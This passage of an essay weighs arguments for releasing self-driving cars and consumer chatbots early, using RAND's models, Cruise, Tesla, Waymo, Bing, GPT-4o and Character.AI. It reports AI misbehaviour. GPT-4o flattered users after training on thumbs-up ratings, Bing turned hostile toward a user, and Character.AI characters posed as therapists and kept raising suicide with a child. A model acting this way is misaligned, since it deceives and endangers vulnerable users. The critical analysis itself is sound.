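| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Self-driving cars cover 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

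In one modeled future, releasing self-driving cars early saves about half a million more people than waiting. Kalra and Groves modeled 500 such futures with different assumptions, and early release saved more lives over the long term in all of them. It also saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, according to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

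As a rough calculation, suppose a country has 37,000 road deaths a year. If self-driving cars cover 5% of the miles and are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 185 people a year. If they cover 80% of the miles and are 90% safer, they save 37,000 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 26,600 a year. The first cars therefore save very few people, and early release matters because the cars start to spread and improve sooner.

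If a one-year delay pushes the whole process back by a year, a full year of the later savings is lost by 2070, which is more than 26,000 lives. If sales and engineering catch up after the delay, the loss is perhaps a few hundred lives. The same arithmetic would seem to favour releasing cars that are slightly worse than human drivers, provided this brought the good ones sooner. At 5% of the miles, cars that were 10% more dangerous would kill an extra 185 people a year, and the later gains could easily outweigh that. Kalra and Groves don't propose this, but it shows that requiring the first cars to be safer than human drivers serves a moral purpose that the long-run total doesn't capture, which is to protect people on the road now from bearing a risk for the benefit of people in 2060.

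The argument also assumes that cars improve faster when many people use them. This is reasonable, since driving more miles on more kinds of road exposes more faults. Kalra and Groves looked for conditions in which waiting would lead to few additional deaths, and found that the cars would have to improve rapidly without wide use, which they thought implausible. But in the scenarios they illustrate, the cars introduced later become nearly perfect only five years after those introduced earlier. Much of the gap in lives saved comes from starting sales twenty years later, and few safety requirements would take that long to meet. A developer might also learn much of what it needs from a few thousand closely monitored cars.

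Kalra and Groves were more cautious than their report's title suggests. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after a crash, even one caused by a fairly safe car, could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life. She said the right policy was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics company developing autonomous vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work. Readers don't have to rely on that assurance, because anyone can change the model's inputs and see how the results change.

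### How many miles it takes to know

The policy of releasing cars when they are 10% safer only works if someone can tell when a car is that safe. Kalra and Paddock showed how hard that is in their 2016 paper *Driving to Safety*, which asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety through test driving alone.

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Written as a chance per mile, this is *F* = 0.0000000109. If a fleet of self-driving cars is exactly as deadly as human drivers, the chance that it covers one mile without a death is 1 − *F*, and the chance that it covers *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. A clean record is convincing only if a fleet that deadly would be unlikely to achieve it. For 95% confidence, the chance has to be no more than 5%:

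(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and when *F* is tiny, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*. So

*n* ≈ 3.0 / *F* = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, provided nobody dies. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Carmakers sometimes use a less demanding standard of 50% confidence for components. That would lower the requirement to about 64 million failure-free miles, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

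This shows only that the cars are no worse than people. To show that they are *better*, the fleet has to be large enough to distinguish the difference from chance. The table gives the miles needed for deaths and for two events that are more common. The last two rows assume 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The 10% row applies Kalra and Paddock's formula to the threshold in *The Enemy of Good*.

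| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no such event during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |
| 10% better than human drivers | 51 billion | 720 million | 290 million |

The hundred-car fleet would need more than two thousand years to drive 51 billion miles, so nobody can show by test driving before release that a car meets the 10% standard for deaths. RAND acknowledges in its summary of *The Enemy of Good* that there was no accepted way to tell when a model had reached a given threshold.

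People who want early release can also use this result, because if proof about deaths is only possible after billions of miles, demanding it in advance amounts to a ban. Kalra and Paddock instead recommended simulations and tests of particular scenarios, then pilot studies on real roads, with regulations that officials revise at scheduled reviews as evidence comes in. A fleet can also produce good evidence about injuries and crashes long before it produces any about deaths, particularly if the improvement is large. By the same formula, showing that cars had halved the injury rate would take roughly 16 million miles, compared with more than a billion for the death rate.

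The formula also assumes that the car and the human benchmark stay the same, but both change. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, says that every software update may invalidate the evidence from miles driven before it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) adds that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline. The human death rate also changes over time, and in the US it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. People also don't report many of their crashes, so a company that counts every scrape its cars are in and compares the total with police reports will make its cars look more dangerous than they are.

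### Cruise: an advertisement, a crash and an incomplete report

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In July 2023 it took out full-page ads in the *New York Times* and several local papers under the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". The ad cited the 42,795 people killed in US car crashes the year before and claimed that Cruise's cars had been the primary contributor to 92% fewer collisions. Dnistran (2023) reports in *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism* that Cruise was seeking a permit to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, with a vote due on August 10. Joan Claybrook, who ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in the 1970s, called it unscrupulous to use those deaths to promote "an unproven and unsafe product". California's utilities commission granted the permit.

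Cruise's figures came from its first million driverless miles. It also reported 54% fewer collisions overall than human drivers in comparable conditions, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. These figures may well have been true, and Cruise was right to compare its cars with people driving in similar places. But human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.01 deaths in a million miles, and less than one reported injury at the national rate. So the advertisement cited a number of deaths alongside a driving record that could provide almost no evidence about deaths. Claybrook's word "unproven" was fair, but "unsafe" also went beyond the evidence, at least as a claim about average harm. She was right that the taxis had got in the way of police and firefighters.

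On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car did so with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. A map error contributed to the car's decision to pull over, because the map didn't show that the car was already in the outermost lane.

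A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, including some who briefed officials that day. Cruise published the findings in January 2024. Cruise had planned to play a video of the whole crash and let officials ask questions. Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that executives had been fixated on correcting news reports that Cruise's car, rather than the human driver, had caused the accident. It did not find that the evidence established intent to mislead.

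NHTSA requires crash reports to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise's report, filed the same afternoon, left out the dragging. So did another report ten days after the crash, even though Cruise had by then given the agency the full video. In November 2024 the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Prosecutors deferred the case on condition that Cruise set up a safety compliance programme and report on it each year.

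The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24, 2023, and the company soon took all its cars off the road. Hours earlier, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had told analysts that "Cruise AVs are involved in far fewer collisions than human drivers" (Hull and Welch, 2023). She may have been right about collisions, but the regulators' complaint was about what Cruise had failed to disclose, which a low collision rate doesn't address.

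The omission also undermined the best reason for releasing cars early. RAND argues that early use saves lives because it exposes faults, which engineers then fix. This crash exposed a fault that no one had found in testing, and Cruise fixed it with a software recall in November. But regulators have to decide whether a fleet may keep running before a fault is fixed, and they can't decide sensibly if the company leaves out the harm its software did.

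GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. According to *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* (Mathews, 2024), GM cited growing competition and the time and cost of expanding, so the crash does not fully explain the decision. Cruise had resumed testing in Houston and other cities, but it never regained its San Francisco service. Kalra's warning about a backlash seems fairly accurate in hindsight, though much of the backlash was about Cruise's candour.

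### Tesla: what a name promises

Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" are driver assistance systems. They steer, brake and accelerate, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. RAND's scenarios, in which a computer replaces a drunk or distracted driver, don't apply to a system that depends on the driver paying attention. These names can make the cars more dangerous if they persuade people that they don't need to pay attention.

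From May 2021 Tesla's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with these features could not drive themselves then and still couldn't in December 2025, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV, which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla's licences in November 2023. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found both names misleading and unlawful. Electrek (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". This closely resembles what LaCroix and colleagues call glosslighting, except that here a judge applied a consumer law to it.

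Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. That is a fair complaint about the regulator, which let Tesla use the names for years while people bought the cars, but the names were still just as misleading to buyers.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV softened this by permanently staying the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend sales. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided any suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The ruling changed how Tesla describes its cars after nearly five years of the disputed advertising, but it didn't require Tesla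 to withdraw the feature or show how safe it was.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report.

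In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to roughly $170 million. They argued that Florida law sets this limit and that excessive punitive damages deter innovation that benefits society. The second point extends the argument against delay to the courts. It holds that if lawsuits make developers too timid, people will die in crashes that better technology would have prevented. That could be true of some awards, but a company that expects to pay when its product contributes to a death also has a reason to make the product safer, so the argument needs an estimate of which effect is larger. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make these systems had died in committee in March.

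Buyers have had less success in suing over the advertising as a group. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed California customers to pursue class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported that the court found no proof that all the class members had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling leaves open whether the statement was false. Tesla has also been settling lawsuits, including one in September 2026 over a death involving Autopilot, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

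### Waymo: a better record, and what it leaves out

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has published comparisons of its crashes with those of human drivers for about a decade. An early comparison covered the 1.3 million miles that Google's cars drove in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, during which they were in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. Kalra and Paddock recount that an outside team at Virginia Tech concluded that the cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers, but had driven too few miles to support conclusions about injuries or deaths.

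Waymo later published much stronger evidence, of a kind that Cruise's advertisement lacked. In 2025 its researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, reported on 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January of that year. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities. However, the research comes from the company's own staff and is about taxis in a few cities.

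A record of 56.7 million miles is still too short to show whether the fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a fleet as deadly as people would have a better than even chance of causing none. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, finds that no company yet has enough data for a statistically credible conclusion about deaths, and criticizes companies for claiming success anyway.

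Koopman also asks which human drivers the cars are compared with. A new robotaxi with the latest airbags and automatic braking, driving slowly on good roads, ought to do better than the average American driver, who may be nineteen, in a twenty-year-old car, or on an icy road. Some of the robotaxi's advantage would then come from the vehicle and the route rather than the software. Koopman grants that the industry has made progress towards fair comparisons. Using drivers in the same cities deals with part of the problem, but the human figures still include drunk drivers and old cars. Whether they should depends on which trips the robotaxis replace. Drunk drivers belong in the comparison if the robotaxi replaces a drunk person's drive home, but if it replaces a ride with a sober professional in a new car, the comparison should be with that driver.

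Koopman's other objection would remain even with perfect data. He imagines that every car in America becomes autonomous tomorrow and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 are children hit on crossings in school zones by cars speeding through red lights. He thinks the public would rightly reject this, because children who had little to do with the old deaths would now bear all the risk. He calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and lists real incidents that could be early signs of them, such as cars driving past stopped school buses or blocking fire engines.

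The example is deliberately extreme, and Koopman doesn't expect it to happen. Someone who cares mainly about the total could answer that returning to human drivers would kill the 30,000 people the cars save. That seems right if the only options are to keep the fleet as it is or return to human drivers, but they rarely are. A company that knows its cars run red lights near schools can keep them away from schools until it has fixed the fault. So hot spots are usually a reason to restrict or repair a fleet, and only occasionally a reason to ban it.

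### When the argument is sound

Koopman and RAND's Kalra and Groves disagree less than it first appears. Koopman thinks that cars need not be perfect, and he sees no reason to hold them back once they meet a reasonable minimum on each kind of safety, including average harm, obeying the rules of the road and not shifting risk onto pedestrians. Kalra and Groves want regulators to accept cars that are moderately better than human drivers. Neither view supports releasing a particular car because self-driving cars in general will one day save lives.

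To use the argument for a particular car, a company needs to have measured how safe that car is, with its current software, on the outcomes it makes claims about. Waymo has done this for injuries, but Cruise had barely begun. The company also needs to compare the car with whatever people would otherwise use. For a driver assistance system, this means an attentive driver in a similar car on the same sort of road without the feature, since comparing motorway miles with all miles would make almost any system look safer. And the company has to tell the regulator promptly what went wrong, including the parts that make it look bad. If it doesn't, people have reason to doubt its safety measurements too, because the company usually supplies those itself.

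A regulator could apply these conditions without requiring billions of miles of driving before the first passenger gets in. It could allow a small fleet after simulations and supervised driving, let the fleet grow once several million miles had given some evidence about injuries, and hold back national sales until there was much more evidence. The number of people exposed at each stage would then depend partly on how much was known about the risk. Had California handled Cruise this way, it might have allowed the company a somewhat larger fleet after the million miles in its advertisement, on the condition that it report every crash in full.

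## Consumer chatbots: the argument for releasing first and correcting in use

Kalra and Groves assumed that self-driving cars would improve faster once many people used them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has based its release policy on a similar idea, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases systems early and in stages to find and correct their faults in use. But while regulators could compare self-driving cars with human drivers, they had no similar benchmark for chatbots. When companies began offering chatbots to the public in 2022 and 2023, nobody had agreed on how safe a conversation with one should be, so each company largely set its own standard.

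### OpenAI's case for early release

The fullest early statement of this argument is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argues that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because people and governments can see what the systems do, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. The developer also gets quick feedback, which OpenAI says is necessary because most expert predictions have been wrong. OpenAI adds that releasing weaker systems first reduces the chance of having only one chance to get a very powerful system right.

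OpenAI had spent more than six months making its GPT-4 model safer before releasing it, but *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) also argues that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", since nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a product. OpenAI had some evidence for this from GPT-3, an earlier model that developers had been building on since 2020. The company found that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

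OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* goes further, arguing that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI arrives in one jump, developers can only practise for that moment, and it makes sense to be very cautious with weak systems. If it arrives through a series of steadily more useful systems, as OpenAI now believes, developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls iterative deployment one of the most important things the company has figured out, and dismisses its old nervousness about releasing GPT-2 as "a misplaced worry". According to The Decoder, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had already objected to that kind of hindsight because GPT-2's gradual release was itself iterative deployment. Altman adds that iterative deployment isn't the company's only safety strategy, and that developers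 may sometimes have to solve serious problems before going on.

Even if progress is gradual, this supports letting some people use today's systems but gives little guidance on how many, or how soon. The argument that society needs time can also support either earlier or slower releases, because releasing a new model every few months gives people more experience of AI but less time to adapt to each version. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in 2023, when it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment and said it would change its plans if the downsides outweighed the benefits.

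Critics doubted that promise. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compares it to an imagined ExxonMobil pledge to do everything environmentalists want in the future, when climate change starts to be a real threat. OpenAI has since set a more definite limit in its *Preparedness Framework*, committing not to deploy models that reach a "High" threshold of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. But the framework covers severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the chatbots discussed below caused more ordinary problems.

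### How many users it takes to find a fault

Releasing first and correcting later works well when a fault does little harm to any one person, people notice and report it, and the developer can undo the damage and is willing to withdraw the product. A chatbot that gets cake recipes wrong meets all these conditions. The approach works much less well if the harm is serious or if nobody connects it with the product.

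Some arithmetic helps show what a developer can and can't learn from early release. Suppose an update seriously harms one in every 100,000 people who use it for a week. If *n* people use it for a week, the chance that it seriously harms at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

| People using the update for a week | Chance of at least one serious case | Expected number of serious cases |
|---|---|---|
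| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 5 million | Nearly 100% | 50 |
| 500 million | Nearly 100% | 5,000 |

OpenAI is right that a laboratory test can miss a fault like this, since even 10,000 testers probably wouldn't come across it. But a release to 300,000 users would probably reveal it. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Releasing the update to all of them at once would harm about 5,000 people in the first week, and OpenAI could have learned most of the same things from a much smaller release.

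The figures in the table also depend on the developer hearing about every case. If it hears about only one in twenty, it needs about 6 million users to have a 95% chance of learning of even one case, and by then the fault will have harmed about 60 people. So when people suffer harm in private, a developer that relies on user reports has to expose many more users to the fault before learning of it.

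### Bing: ten days from launch to limits

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Microsoft talked about the launch mostly in terms of competition. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "the race starts today" and told The Verge he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name, so the extra weeks of caution OpenAI took with its own product didn't protect Bing's users.

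Microsoft did at first restrict access with a waiting list. Within days, users were publishing disturbing conversations. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked with the chatbot for about two hours, and its replies included declarations of love and advice to leave his wife. A student in Munich who had published some of its hidden instructions received replies that treated him as a threat. Others checked Microsoft's launch demonstration and found wrong figures in the chatbot's summary of a company's accounts.

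Microsoft wrote that long sessions could confuse the model, and that it hadn't fully foreseen that people would use the chatbot for entertainment. It also said that the only way to improve such a product was to have people use it. On February 17 it limited users to five questions per conversation and fifty per day. It relaxed the limits within days, while it was still working on the problem.

Bing is a fairly good case for iterative deployment. The harm seems to have been mostly upset and misinformation. The failures were highly visible because journalists were among the first users, and the public embarrassment gave Microsoft a strong reason to hurry. It acted ten days after the launch. Bing is weaker evidence that only wide use could have revealed the fault. Microsoft had tested earlier versions in India, and in November 2022 a user had complained on the company's support forum about rude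 replies from a chatbot called "Sidney", a spelling of Bing's internal code name. Roose found the problem in one evening by talking to the chatbot for a long time, which testers could have done too.

### GPT-4o: users liked it and some testers didn't

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

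The review explains how training probably caused this. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

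Before the launch, the automated tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

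The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. Among other things, it measured how often people clicked thumbs up, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn those clicks. A model that flatters people should do well on a test of whether they like its answers. The testers' doubts were vague, but they were more independent evidence about whether the model was flattering users.

OpenAI then corrected its mistake quickly. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas Tesla used its disputed product names for years. No court or regulator ordered the withdrawal. OpenAI was monitoring early use, and many users were publicly mocking the chatbot's flattery.

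OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and planned to offer some updates first to volunteers. The programmer Simon Willison, who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, was "delighted" with the longer review and compared it to a good engineering report on an outage (Willison, 2025).

But the quick correction only undid the update. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, ChatGPT had already been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while, and the update made this much worse. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, two weeks before the update, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the company denied responsibility. Also in August, OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with a newer model, but restored it for paying customers within days because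 so many users missed it. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Many people spot silly praise at once, but dependence that grows over months is much harder to see from outside, and the person affected may not want to report it. The protests also showed how an early release can make correction harder, because some users may be strongly attached to a chatbot by the time the company decides to withdraw it.

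### Character.AI: an AI friend and a shorter wait

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 after it reportedly refused to release a chatbot they had developed, according to Fortune (2025). They founded Character.AI, which in September 2022 launched a service for chatting with invented characters, celebrities and characters based on users' own descriptions.

Shazeer explained the hurry in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), a conversation with Sarah Wang of the venture capital firm a16z, which had invested in the company. He said an AI doctor would take longer to launch because the company would have to be very careful about false information. "But friends you can do really fast", he added, because a friend is entertainment and making things up is a feature. He saw loneliness as a huge unmet need and wanted to move fast because the technology was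 ready "right now, not in 5 years when we solve all the problems". Wang remarked that this was a big contrast with self-driving cars, and Shazeer asked what standard people hold a comic book to.

He had a point about entertainment, but people don't use a chatbot only for the purpose its maker has in mind, and unlike a comic book, it can reply to a child who confides in it. Wang said that Character.AI's daily users spent an average of two hours a day on it. According to a lawsuit against the company, some of its popular characters claimed to be mental health professionals. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts a test by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised to keep everything private. The "friend" was therefore also doing some of the doctor's work, but it had been released without the wait that a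 "doctor" would have required.

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using the service in April 2023, soon after he turned 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) alleges that he became dependent on the chatbots, that they engaged him in sexual conversations, and that one kept bringing up suicide after he had mentioned it. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot never told him to seek help from a human. She also quoted Shazeer as saying that he had wanted to "launch as fast as we can".

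Sewell's parents saw that something was wrong and took him to a therapist, who met him five times. According to the complaint, neither they nor the therapist knew that the chatbots might be the cause, so they could not have reported the fault. The people who create characters on the service can't read other users' conversations with them. Character.AI had the conversations, so it was much better placed to notice the problem.

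Garcia also alleges that the founders knew of the danger before the launch. Google had reportedly rejected their earlier chatbot for not meeting its safety and fairness standards. Both men co-wrote a Google paper warning that people extend social expectations to human-like systems, even when they know they aren't talking to a human. The app was nevertheless rated for ages 12 and over until about July 2024. The paper shows that they knew of the general risk, but not that they foresaw a death, and the parties settled before a trial could test her claims.

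More families sued. In December 2024 Garcia's lawyers filed a second case, in Texas, according to Michigan Public (2024). The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, sued in September 2025. In a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), another mother testified that her son had survived but needed constant monitoring in a residential treatment centre. Kentucky has also brought a civil enforcement action against the company and its founders (Kentucky Attorney General, *Complaint*).

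Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output as it protects other media. This is roughly Shazeer's comic-book comparison used as a legal defence. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. Free-speech advocates thought she had dealt with the question too hastily, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. Their concern is reasonable, because a broad ruling could affect other uses of AI to express ideas, but whether the output is speech is a separate question from whether the product is safe for a 14-year-old.

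By March 2025, the company said it had added new safety measures over the past year, according to Insurance Journal (2025). That October, after the lawsuits, the Senate hearing and questions from regulators, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. Shazeer hadn't wanted to wait five years to solve the problems. The ban took full effect on November 25, more than three years after the launch and about 21 months after Sewell's death.

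Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy. Garcia's complaint put the company's running costs in 2024 at $30 million a month and its paying subscribers at about 139,000. At $9.99 a month each, those subscribers would have brought in only about $1.4 million.

In early December a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the Character.AI app with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology and other assets for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The larger deal includes $24.7 million in cash and covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*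 (2026). Character.AI says it won't transfer under-18s' accounts or data. The court still has to approve both sales, and a hearing is set for December 7 and 8.

Deleting a child's chats may not undo their use in training. Character.AI has said that it trains its models on users' conversations, and Jones points out that a model can retain personal information after the company deletes the original chats. In November a coalition of state attorneys general asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and models trained on it, from the sale. In one precedent, from 2022, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers had to destroy any models it had built with data collected from young children through its Kurbo app.

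Google reportedly paid nearly $3 billion in 2024 to rehire the founders and license their company's technology. They had already profited when Garcia brought the first lawsuit against the company over a death. In 2025 Garcia told the reporter Harrison Dupré that neither founder should have the right to keep building products for people. OpenAI hired Shazeer in 2026, according to Harrison Dupré. No court has found either man liable. But iterative deployment depends on developers having a reason to correct their faults, and that reason is weaker if they can leave with most of the gains before the company faces the consequences.

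### Did the users agree to be the test?

Garcia objects to this approach in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, saying "they're experimenting on our kids". Researchers who experiment on people normally have to explain the risks, let participants refuse, and get a parent's permission if the participant is a child. Bing's first users had at least signed up for a preview. ChatGPT's users didn't know they were trying out a new personality in April 2025, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. A pupil whose school has bought a chatbot may have even less choice.

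Defenders can reply that makers learn from every new product while customers bear the risks, and that nobody could ask hundreds of millions of people to approve each software update. They can also point to more cautious releases. OpenAI says it may limit risky systems to trusted users or constrained settings, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Using volunteers who know what they are testing largely answers the objection about consent. By the earlier arithmetic, 300,000 of them would probably be enough to encounter a one-in-100,000 harm.

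Studying adult volunteers, however, would probably not show how a chatbot affects a lonely 14-year-old, and it would be wrong to recruit lonely 14-year-olds for a study. Developers can learn part of the answer without involving children. In June 2024 a tester for Garcia's side opened a Character.AI account as a 13-year-old and created a character with the instruction that it would never kiss anyone. After a few exchanges, the character's replies described kissing the user. Garcia's side had an incentive to find failures, but its tests took only about two hours, and Character.AI could have run the same tests before it allowed children to use the product.

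## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto: the argument that progress requires AI

The venture capital firm a16z, which invested in Character.AI, also produced the best-known general argument for hurrying. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen, who had earlier co-founded the web browser company Netscape, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) that October. He defends no particular product in it. His argument runs roughly like this:

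1. Economic growth brings knowledge, health and higher living standards, and a society that stops growing turns to infighting and decays.
2. Growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, so lasting growth has to come from technology.
3. AI is a "universal problem solver", and medicine is one of many fields it could transform.
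4. AI could therefore prevent a great many deaths, and people who slow it down are to blame for those deaths.

Andreessen concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths a blocked AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He doesn't say whether a six-month safety test counts as deceleration, but he lists "tech ethics", "risk management", "trust and safety" (the usual name for the teams that deal with abuse on a company's products) and the "Precautionary Principle" among the names for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. He says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but an accusation of murder is normally made against people.

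The precautionary principle has several versions. Under a mild one, a lack of full proof of harm doesn't excuse inaction. A strict one would hold back anything not shown to be safe. Andreessen complains that the principle would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire, but that is a fair objection only to the strict version.

The manifesto mattered in Washington because of who wrote it. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Andreessen had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and would soon be a star guest at Schumer's forum on AI. The headline of Meyer's (2023) *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* sums up one criticism of the manifesto. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* argues that Andreessen is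 attacking a straw man, since most people who want rules for AI like technology well enough.

### Effective accelerationism, and whether anyone can stop the machine

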